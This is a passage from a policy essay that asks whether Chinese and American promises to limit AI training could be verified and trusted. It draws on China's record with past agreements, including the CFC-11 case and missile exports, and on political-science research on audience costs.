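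Military-civil fusion makes it harder for a rival judging compliance to tell commercial work from military work. A lab could train a model under a contract with a university that does military research, on a cluster that a city government owns. None of those parties would look like a military program from outside. The CAC, which registers China's commercial models, might not know about the work either. Article 3 of the intelligence law puts military intelligence under the party's Central Military Commission, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* concluded that nobody outside that commission would direct it. So the CAC could mistakenly certify, in good faith, that every lab was complying.

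Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that outsiders exaggerate how well fusion works. Much of it was still an aspiration, they wrote, and bureaucracy and established defense companies kept many private firms out. They also noted that the United States tries to bring commercial technology into its own military. The Pentagon buys models from American labs, so Beijing has similar reasons to doubt an American promise that covers only civilian work. The two countries differ in how an outsider could find out about a violation.

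### Who could expose a violation?

If the party told a lab to break an international limit on AI, Chinese courts would be unlikely to help the lab refuse. A company can complain if an intelligence agency exceeds its powers, but Tanner found no procedure in the law for suspending an improper demand. American companies, by contrast, had gone to court over similar demands. Chinese judges answer to the party, and in 2017 the head of China's Supreme People's Court told them to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

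Journalists would have trouble too. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. Former employees take a large risk when they speak out, even over ordinary disputes. Li Hongyuan left Huawei after a disagreement over his contract. The company accused him of extortion, and the police held him for 251 days before releasing him without charge in August 2019.

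Li's case still became national news a few months later, and many people online were furious with Huawei. People inside the industry have also leaked information about AI labs, telling Bloomberg about the travel limits and Reuters that Zhipu, another Chinese lab, was late with its next model. But those leaks concerned inconvenient or embarrassing facts, and a source would probably be more afraid to reveal a secret military project.

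The travel limits make it harder for a witness to reach foreign officials. A researcher who wants to describe a violation safely has to leave China, ideally with family, and Beijing now requires some researchers' relatives to get permission to travel too. The government appears to have introduced these limits to stop leaks of technology, and a CAC investigation has a similar purpose. Stan (2026) reported in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator was investigating whether data from DeepSeek and Moonshot had reached Anthropic. An outsider can't tell from such measures whether Beijing is protecting commercial secrets or preparing to hide something.

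### How an outsider could tell control from concealment

Tighter control may therefore leave a rival no more confident than before. Suppose a Chinese promise has a persistence of 0.9. With loose control over labs, enforcement might be 0.75 and completeness 0.9. With tight control, enforcement might rise to 0.95 and completeness fall to 0.7.

| | Persistence | Enforcement | Completeness | Chance of compliance |
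|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose control** | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| **Tight control** | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

These values are invented, but the direction is plausible, since foreigners have already reacted this way to the intelligence law. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Article 7 led countries to scrutinize Chinese companies and citizens in general, including those that had done nothing wrong.

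To raise its estimate of completeness, the United States would need evidence that an honest government is much more likely to provide than a cheating one. If C is the current estimate, a is the chance that an honest government would provide the evidence and b is the chance that a cheating one would, the new estimate is

C × a / (C × a + (1 − C) × b)

Publicly punishing a lab would be only weak evidence that the government was complying, because a cheating government could fine a small company for show while protecting a secret project elsewhere. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, completeness rises only from 0.70 to 0.76 and the chance of compliance rises to 0.65, which is below the trust threshold of 0.67. A heavy penalty for a lab with military customers would be stronger evidence, because a cheating government would be giving up something it wanted.

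Letting inspectors interview researchers in private would be more convincing. Beijing would have to exempt those conversations from its secrecy and espionage laws and let the researchers and their families travel. A cheating government would find this dangerous, since it couldn't be sure everyone would stay quiet. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, completeness rises to 0.93 and the chance of compliance to 0.80. A refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating, because an honest government might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets and avoid setting a precedent.

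Inspectors could also compare labs' declarations with the electricity their computers use. They would need records of how many advanced chips China had made and imported, where each large cluster was, and how much electricity it used. Xiao Yi's falsified statistics are a reason to measure the power at the site instead of relying on a city's figures. For training abroad, inspectors could check a Chinese lab's declarations against the foreign operator's records. If the two repeatedly matched, the lab's declarations about its computers inside China would deserve more trust, but inspectors still couldn't use them to find a cluster the state had never listed.

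## What does China's record with international agreements show?

Inspectors would need years to build reliable records of China's chips and electricity, so the US government would at first judge whether China would keep a promise on AI largely by how it has kept earlier ones. China's record is mixed. It has obeyed most trade rulings against it and closed factories that were making a banned gas. But it has also rejected a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea and, according to Britain, broken a treaty on Hong Kong.

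### What counts as compliance

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), a yearly assessment for Congress, uses "violation" only for a breach of a legally binding agreement. For political commitments, it discusses "adherence" instead. If officials suspect a breach but can't establish it, the report uses the term "concern".

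Even a well-documented record of compliance can mislead. By the 1990s many scholars had noticed that states usually kept their agreements, even though other states rarely punished breaches. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, a government's lack of capacity, or economic and social changes outside its control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly sign agreements they expect to keep. Their analogy is a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals. At concerts, those orchestras play about as many wrong notes as the orchestras in a rival district that made no cuts, but they may simply have switched to easier music.

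Downs and his coauthors defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as an agreement gets deeper. Their example has two countries with tariffs of 100 percent that value each period at 95 percent of the one before. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent tariff cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

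Several famous arms treaties were shallow by this measure. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms agreement examined in the paper, and had the most violations. The paper acknowledges that some treaties from the end of the Cold War were deeper and that states kept them without much enforcement, but the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time.

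If a country kept nine promises that required little sacrifice but broke the only one that required a lot, its compliance rate would be 90 percent. Washington could infer little from that rate about whether the country would comply with a cap on AI training, which would also require a lot.

### Missile exports and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In February 1992 China promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The United States lifted sanctions in return, but imposed new ones the following year after concluding that China had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile. China maintained that the M-11's range was too short for the guidelines to cover it. China made a narrower promise in 1994, and in 2000 it said it would not help any country develop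 missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

The Chinese government itself has since stopped transferring complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), but Chinese companies still sell parts and materials. In 2022 American officials asked Beijing to stop a number of these sales, but most of the cases remained unresolved. The State Department said in April 2026 that companies and individuals in China were Iran's main source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missiles.

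Beijing may not approve of this trade. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, said in Defense Priorities' *China’s missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026) that Chinese leaders seemed nervous about it and that the sales might be illicit. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, was less generous in 2017. He said that for 20 years China had not devoted enough effort to stopping the exports, and that "over time it becomes a choice". His argument is persuasive because Beijing can quickly make companies obey orders it cares about.

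The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, required China to give up less. It recognizes China as one of five states that may have nuclear weapons, but forbids it to help others get them. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The Clinton administration decided against sanctions because it had no evidence that the Chinese government had willfully helped. In 1996 China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities that international inspectors couldn't monitor.

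The treaty also obliges its members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that China has about 620 warheads and describes it as the only one of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers that is significantly expanding its arsenal. American officials put China's earlier arsenal at roughly 200 warheads.

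China replies that the United States and Russia still have far more warheads. Its disarmament ambassador called demands for three-way talks "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", Newsday reported. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that in April 2026 another Chinese official said Beijing had no interest in talks on strategic stability, which he saw as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament to other countries. The treaty sets no ceiling on warheads, so it's hard to call the buildup a clear violation. If governments only promised to negotiate AI limits later, it could be just as hard to show that one of them had broken the promise.

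### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, never ratified it, and the treaty has not entered into force. Beijing says it has observed a moratorium on testing since then. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said China had carried out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He said China had muffled the seismic signal using a method known as decoupling.

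The public evidence doesn't settle whether China conducted a secret nuclear test. According to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026), the head of the test ban's monitoring organization said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. But the sensors can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, later described a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur test site that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. He called it a "probable explosion" and said the signal didn't look like mining.

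China denied the test and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own testing, which Trump had called for in 2025. Earlier US statements give some reason for caution about the accusation. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about Chinese testing but did not conclude that China had carried out covert tests, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in response to news reports that said it had. The department's April 2025 compliance report didn't mention Chinese testing, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Officials may have held back secret intelligence until 2026, or the administration may have become more willing to accuse China.

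Closer seismic monitoring would help to establish whether the alleged Chinese nuclear test took place. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported Yeaw's statement that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own test site in Nevada. China might have refused in order to protect other military secrets, even if it had conducted no test, but the refusal is a poor precedent for placing monitors near a sensitive Chinese data center.

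The evidence on biological weapons is weaker still. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. American officials believe it had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, while Beijing says it never had one. In the 2025 report, the State Department said that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses and was using AI in it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The convention allows defensive research and has no inspection system, so the same laboratory could be legal or illegal depending on what its scientists intend. Governments would have a similar problem with a ban on AI that could design weapons, since scientists may use the same model to develop medicines.

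### Trade rulings and purchase targets

China has lost more than a dozen cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in 2001, and has usually changed the offending rule afterwards. In 2014, for instance, the WTO ruled against its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China dropped its export quotas in January 2015 and its export taxes that May.

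Obeying a ruling doesn't always produce the result the other side wanted. In 2012 a WTO panel found that China was illegally shutting foreign companies out of its card payments market. China changed its rules, but American Express didn't get a license to process payments in yuan until 2020. WTO rulings don't require compensation for past losses, so a country can protect an industry until it loses a case and then comply with little penalty. A similar rule would be dangerous for AI, because a lab could keep any models it had trained before the ruling.

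China did much worse on the Phase One trade deal, which it signed with Trump in January 2020. It promised to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). That was about $14 billion less than at the 2017 rate, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

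Beijing blamed the pandemic and disrupted supply chains. Chad Bown, the trade economist who tracked the purchases, partly agreed. He told The Diplomat (2022) that the target was unrealistic from the start. Boeing couldn't deliver its 737 MAX after two crashes, and tariffs had already reduced American car exports. In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, Bown (2022) concluded that governments should avoid deals they can't fulfill when something unexpected happens. A cap on AI training is easier to keep in one respect, because a government can stop an activity more reliably than it can make companies buy things.

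China did better at first on the purchases it promised in the 2025 trade truce. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the White House said that China would buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year. Bessent later gave the deadline as the end of February, and in January 2026 he said China had met the target. State companies made most of the purchases, so the government didn't have to persuade private buyers to pay more than they would for Brazilian beans. China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028, a commitment it hasn't yet completed.

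The two governments fell into a dispute over an earlier truce because its terms were vague. In May 2025 they agreed to lower tariffs, and China agreed to suspend or remove other retaliatory measures. Within about three weeks, Trump accused China of breaking the deal by approving rare-earth exports too slowly, and China accused the US of breaking it with new restrictions on chips. The governments hadn't publicly specified how quickly China had to issue export licenses or whether new chip controls were allowed.

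### Cyber theft, the South China Sea and Hong Kong

Xi made two security promises beside Obama at the White House on September 25, 2015. One was that China would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Obama made the same promise for the United States. The two leaders didn't ban spying for national security, so an American company with military customers could still be a permitted target.

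The security company FireEye found in 2016 that successful break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The US had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces. Some of the hacking may have moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch.

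In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets for years in association with the ministry. China called the charges fabricated. If the American account is right, the promise lasted about three years at most, even though the leader who made it was still in power.

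Xi's other promise was that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it had built artificial islands on reefs. By 2018 China had built runways and hangars for fighter jets on three of the islands and, according to US officials, installed missiles. Beijing said these were necessary defenses and accused the US Navy of militarizing the sea. Anyone with satellite images could see the construction, but Xi hadn't defined militarization and had stated only an intention, which China could later change.

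In July 2016, a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified, ruled for the Philippines in a case over the South China Sea. It found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China had refused to take part and declared the ruling void, arguing that the dispute was about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the tribunal had no power to decide. The convention makes such rulings binding but provides no way to enforce them.

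China also made a binding agreement on Hong Kong. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised that the city would keep a high degree of autonomy and its existing rights and freedoms for 50 years after its return in 1997. China's foreign ministry said in 2017 that the treaty was a historical document with no practical significance. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature, and in 2021 it rewrote the city's election rules to exclude critics. Britain declared China to be in "ongoing non-compliance" with the treaty. Beijing replied that Hong Kong was an internal matter and that Britain had no right to supervise it.

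China kept much of its agreement on Hong Kong for two decades, while the city was useful to its economy and posed little threat to the Communist Party. Large protests in 2019 gave the party a much stronger reason to break the agreement. The incentive to break an AI limit could grow just as suddenly if a new method made the forbidden models far more valuable.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

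The clearest evidence on whether Beijing can correct its own companies concerns CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The gas destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had stopped. Emissions should then have declined steadily, because the only remaining source would have been leaks from old foam and equipment.

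In 2018 scientists working with the US government's atmospheric monitoring network reported that global emissions had instead risen since about 2013. They suspected a source in eastern Asia but couldn't say which country it was in.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues located much of it the following year. They used measurements from stations at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island. CFC-11 levels there jumped when the wind came from polluted areas. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes would have traveled and worked out which sources could have produced the jumps.

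Researchers reported in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly because of Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. This rise accounted for roughly half or more of the global increase. The rest could have come from places the two stations couldn't monitor well, including much of western China.

The measurements couldn't identify the companies. Investigators from a British environmental group and reporters from The New York Times had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. Rigby's team concluded that the increase probably came from new production, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, which also noted that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. Chinese officials at first said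 their inspections had found only small quantities, too little to explain the rise.

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China then fell quickly, to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019. That was some 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–17 and slightly less than before the violations began. Two other gases associated with making CFC-11 had declined a year or two earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already shrinking in 2017 and 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the scandal became public, and the later inspections may not explain the whole decline.

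The central government doesn't appear to have cheated. It gained almost nothing from the gas and acted against the companies once foreigners had measured it, though local officials may have protected some plants. Downs and his coauthors had cited the Montreal Protocol as a shallow agreement, since most of the cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it. But an agreement that requires little of a state can still be expensive for its companies. In 2013, a small foam maker that obeyed the ban paid more for materials than a competitor that ignored it.

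Enforcement also came too late to undo all the damage. The violations continued for about five years before scientists identified them publicly, and foam and equipment in eastern China may contain up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than they did before 2013. Most of that gas will leak out over the coming decades. Similarly, if a lab broke an AI limit and Beijing punished it five years later, the trained model would still exist, and others might already have copies.

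### Which promises would an AI limit resemble?

The table compares the cases. The cost and precision entries are rough judgments. Cost means the cost to the Chinese government unless the entry names someone else.

| Promise | Legal form | Cost of keeping it | Precision | Ease of detecting a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile exports** | Political | Medium | Mixed | Medium | State sales ended, company sales continued |
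| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Binding | Low at first | Low on disarmament | Medium | Past aid to Pakistan, growing arsenal |
| **Nuclear testing halt** | Signed treaty, not in force | Medium | High | Hard for small tests | Disputed |
| **Biological weapons ban** | Binding | Unknown | Low for research | Very hard | Disputed |
| **WTO rulings** | Binding | Low to medium | High | Easy | Mostly obeyed |
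| **Phase One purchases** | Binding | High | Very high | Easy | 57 percent met |
| **2025 soybean purchases** | Political | Low | High | Easy | First target met |
| **Commercial hacking** | Political | High | Low | Hard | Probably kept for a time, then broken |
| **Spratly Islands statement** | Political | High | Low | Easy | Not kept |
| **South China Sea ruling** | Binding | High | High | Easy | Rejected |
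| **Hong Kong treaty** | Binding | High after 2019 | Medium | Easy | Broken, according to Britain |
| **CFC-11 ban** | Binding | Low for the state, higher for foam makers | High | Medium | Companies broke it, then emissions fell |

Whether China kept its commitments seems to have depended more on what it had to give up than on whether they were legally binding. It ignored two binding obligations that threatened its territorial claims or the party's control, and met a political commitment to buy soybeans. The breaches in the South China Sea and Hong Kong were easy to detect, but that didn't prevent them because other governments weren't willing to impose a penalty large enough to change Beijing's mind.

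A strict cap on training compute would be expensive for China, like those two cases, but negotiators could define it as precisely as a trade rule. Enforcement on companies would look more like the CFC-11 case, and should be easier in one way, because far fewer companies can train the largest models than can make foam. But a training run doesn't release anything that a station in South Korea could measure, so Beijing would have to let outsiders in. It has refused seismic stations near Lop Nur, but it accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants and some of its civilian nuclear reactors.

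The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions, would most resemble the hacking pledge, because it is a vague political commitment about secret activities and a breach could go unnoticed for years. The planned channel for AI incidents would be easier to keep, but it would help only if both sides answered. The two countries' defense ministries set up a direct line in 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

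A compliance rate based on these cases wouldn't be a reliable guide for negotiators, because it would depend on how the promises were counted. A strict reader might say that China kept three of the 12 promises (the WTO rulings, the first soybean target and, eventually, the CFC-11 ban), or 25 percent. If the same reader counted 15 WTO rulings separately and decided that China had obeyed 13 of them, the rate would rise to 15 out of 26, or 58 percent, without any change in China's behavior.

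The choice of cases also affects how reliable China looks. Famous breaches get more attention than the routine agreements on mail or aviation that China keeps every day, and some breaches may still be secret. Several of the accusations come from the United States, which has abandoned agreements of its own and has an interest in how others judge its rival. The promises span four decades, during which China became much stronger and so had less to fear from retaliation.

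A small AI agreement would give each government more relevant evidence than past agreements on other subjects. If China reported incidents promptly for two years, American officials would learn whether its labs told the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the truth and whether the CAC passed it on. They would learn much less about whether the Chinese government would give up a model it badly wanted.

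## Are democracies' promises more credible than those of one-party states?

Research since the 1990s doesn't show that democracies have a clear general advantage over other states in keeping their word. Many political scientists have expected one, because voters can punish a leader who breaks a promise. If they were right, Beijing could trust an American promise on AI more than Washington could trust a Chinese one. Voters do dislike leaders who go back on their word, but they accept excuses easily, and in some one-party states senior officials can punish a leader too.

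### How an audience cost works

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to carry out a public promise or threat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) used the idea to explain how governments in a crisis convince each other that they are serious. Every government wants its rival to believe that it will fight, so saying so proves little. In Fearon's model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at each moment either one can attack, back down or escalate. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses at home by backing down.

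Suppose conceding is worth −2 to a leader and war is worth −5, so he would rather concede. If he publicly threatens war and would lose support worth another 4 by backing down, conceding is now worth −6, so he would rather fight. A rival who understands this has a reason to give way. The threat is also some evidence that the leader would fight, because a leader who valued war at −10 would be more reluctant to make it. He would still back down if the rival held firm, and would lose 6 instead of 2.

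Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He expected democracies to have stronger audiences, and so to be able to show their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

### From threats to promises of restraint

Fearon's argument was about threats made during a crisis. The public usually learns within days or weeks whether a leader has carried out such a threat, but a lab could break a promised limit on AI training years later without anyone outside noticing. The leader who breaks the promise may also be a successor who campaigned against it and would lose political support by keeping it.

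The best evidence on threats comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz told Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president stayed out from the start. In another, he threatened to send troops and then didn't. Support for the president was 16 percentage points lower when he made the empty threat. Most of those who disapproved objected that he hadn't done what he said he would.

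Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), came closer to testing a promise of restraint. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and added versions in which the president promised to stay out of the war but then joined it. In some versions he said he had received new information, and military experts agreed with the change.

| President's first statement | What he did | Approval |
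|---|---|---|
| **Would stay out** | Stayed out | 51% |
| **Would stay out** | Fought | 41% |
| **Would stay out** | Fought, citing new information | 51% |
| **Would fight** | Fought | 53% |
| **Would fight** | Stayed out | 29% |
| **Would fight** | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

To measure the penalty for inconsistency, the researchers compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. The penalty was 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out. If the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking that promise was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

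So voters punished a leader for abandoning restraint, but about half as much as for an empty threat. One possible reason is that the threat was tied to a specific action, while people may have understood the promise to mean only that the president would stay out for now. If so, voters would punish a leader more for breaking a promise on AI with a precise limit and an end date than for breaking joint "guardrails" that nobody has defined. But the story was about a war, and people may care less about whether a president keeps his word on computing.

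### Do leaders pay these costs in practice?

Survey respondents learn of a broken threat and immediately say what they think of it. In real life, people may not hear that a threat was broken, or may have forgotten the threat itself. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided clear commitments and warned of unspecified consequences, which let them later claim they had followed through.

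They also found that people cared more about what a leader did than whether it matched what he had said. When Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898, for example, the British public was demanding a tough response before the prime minister committed himself by publishing his diplomatic letters. A retreat would have been unpopular even if he had never published them. The researchers found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

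Statistical studies seemed to support Fearon, but Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser questioned the data behind them in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Many disputes in the standard databases involved no explicit threat. When Downes and Sechser examined cases in which one state clearly threatened another to make it change its behavior, democracies were no more successful than other states.

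Supporters of the theory reply that leaders avoid threats that would damage them politically if abandoned, so historians rarely see that damage. The historical record therefore probably understates audience costs, which also makes the theory difficult to test. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, add that researchers have traditionally used a country's democracy score as a substitute for its audience costs. Democracies differ from other states in many ways, such as how openly they debate policy, so it is hard to tell from these scores which difference matters.

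### Are democracies more reliable allies?

Alliances are a better comparison for an AI agreement in one respect, because they are promises about future behavior that may last for decades. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that elections weaken such promises. Different groups win power at different times, and those in office when an ally asks for help may never have wanted the alliance. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to the aid of allies at war.

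Leeds reached the opposite conclusion in her 2003 study of alliances in wartime, which counted a violation only if the treaty covered the war in question. She found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their promises, but that major powers were more likely to. The United States and China are both major powers, so only the finding about democracies favors the United States.

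Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a legislature's involvement makes a democracy's promises more credible, because a government that has to win over lawmakers learns beforehand what it will be able to carry out. That argument applies to an AI agreement that Congress approves, but it gives Beijing no reassurance about a political commitment that Trump makes by himself.

Research on alliances also suggests that the mix of governments matters. Leeds found in 1999 that two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. The United States and China are therefore the kind of pair that finds cooperation hardest, although studies of allies and trading partners provide only limited evidence about two rivals.

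### Who can punish the leader of a one-party state?

A dictator who doesn't face voters may still face colleagues who can remove him. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) identified three conditions for audience costs. Groups at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must object to his backing down, and foreign governments must be able to see that these groups might punish him. Senior officials in many autocracies meet these conditions. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly because of how he had handled the Cuban missile crisis and other foreign crises.

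Weeks found that democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most kinds of autocracy, including one-party states. The main exceptions were regimes in which one man controlled appointments and the security services, so his colleagues couldn't safely organize against him. Weeks' results are therefore less reassuring about China the more Xi's government has become that kind of regime.

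The Chinese public can also punish its government for backing down. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Jessica Chen Weiss compared two US-China crises. The Chinese government allowed large protests after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented protests after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. Weiss argued that allowing a nationalist protest shows resolve, because the crowd could turn against the government if the government gave in, and that preventing one shows the government wants room to compromise.

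This method works badly for a promise to limit AI. Nationalist crowds demand that Beijing stand up to Washington, so they would be unlikely to protest if it broke a promise to Washington. Xi would be more likely to anger them by signing a limit that looked like an American attempt to hold China back.

Survey experiments have found audience costs in China as well. In a study published in 2019, Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked Chinese citizens about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first made an explicit threat, but they approved of vague threats that led to nothing. They also approved more of restraint when the government presented it as a way to succeed later. In a 2021 study, Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen also found that Chinese citizens disapproved of empty threats, and linked this to concern for the country's international reputation.

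These studies were about standing up to foreigners, so they don't show that the Chinese public would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. But Weiss and Dafoe's result on delayed success suggests that Xi could defend an AI limit at home, for example by saying that China would use the time to build its own chip industry. That explanation would worry Washington because it implies that China would abandon the limit once it was ready.

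Ordinary Americans seem to expect dictators to lose about as much public approval as democratic leaders do when they back down from a threat. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Some read that the leader had threatened to attack and then backed down. Respondents thought this would lower his approval among his own people by 27 points if the country was a democracy and by 30 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found threats from the two kinds of leader about equally believable. American officials who know more about Chinese politics might judge differently.

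### What constrains Xi?

In March 2018, China's legislature voted 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. The change was partly symbolic, because Xi's more powerful positions as head of the party and the military never had a formal term limit. But the vote ended the expectation that he would step down after ten years. He began a third term as party leader in October 2022 and filled the party's highest body with allies.

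The officials best placed to organize against Xi have also become weaker. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. Outsiders disagree about whether such purges show that Xi has no rivals or that he fears some. Either way, a general who objected to a broken promise on AI would have good reason to keep quiet.

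The end of the zero-Covid policy shows how quickly Xi can change course. For almost three years, the government used lockdowns and mass testing to stop nearly every outbreak, and Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022. A month later, a fire in a locked-down part of Ürümqi killed ten people, and crowds protested in several large cities. On December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

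The protests probably helped end the policy, but the government had already relaxed some rules two weeks before the fire, the virus was spreading faster than officials could contain it, and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. The protesters wanted Xi to abandon his commitment, so we can't tell from their success whether people would make him keep one.

Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died in the two months after China's zero-Covid restrictions ended. Xi had linked himself closely to the policy, but he kept all his positions and began a third term as president in March 2023. If he could survive that reversal, he could probably survive leaving an AI agreement. But if he still wanted an unpopular agreement, he could also keep it for longer than an American president could, as he did with zero-Covid.

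How long a Chinese promise lasts therefore depends heavily on Xi, who is 73 and has no obvious successor. The 2009 study of alliances found that a change of leader had no effect on democracies' commitments, but that other countries' alliances were more likely to end early when a new leader with different supporters took over. American presidents change more often but on a schedule Beijing knows, while Washington can't know when Xi will leave or who will replace him.

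### Would anyone punish a broken promise on AI?

An audience can punish only a breach that it sees and minds. The political cost that a leader should expect from breaking a promise is therefore

expected cost = A × s × m

where A is the full penalty for an open and unexcused breach, s is the chance that the public learns of it, and m is the share of the penalty that remains after the leader has given his excuse. In the earlier example in which cheating was worth 5 and mutual restraint 4, a leader whose rival was complying gained 1 by cheating. If A is 3, he would keep a promise that he could break only openly and without an excuse. If the public has an even chance of finding out and his excuse halves the penalty, the expected cost is 0.75, and cheating pays.

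The most obvious excuse is that the rival cheated first. Trump gave Russian violations as his reason for leaving two arms treaties. Voters can't check such a claim when it rests on secret intelligence about a Chinese data center. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the president's explanation cut the penalty from 12 points to 2, which would make m about one-sixth. With A at 3, the expected penalty would then be 0.5, even if everyone knew about the breach. An inspection body that both governments accepted would make it harder for a leader to get away with a false accusation.

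Trump might break a promise even if voters would punish him for it. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment from the weeks after the 2016 election, found that Republicans and Democrats would punish him equally for an empty threat. But he can't run for president again, and Snyder and Borghard point out that a leader about to leave office may not care about being punished. He has also told Americans that whoever wins super intelligence wins, so voters who believed him might punish him for signing a limit at all.

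### What Americans think of AI

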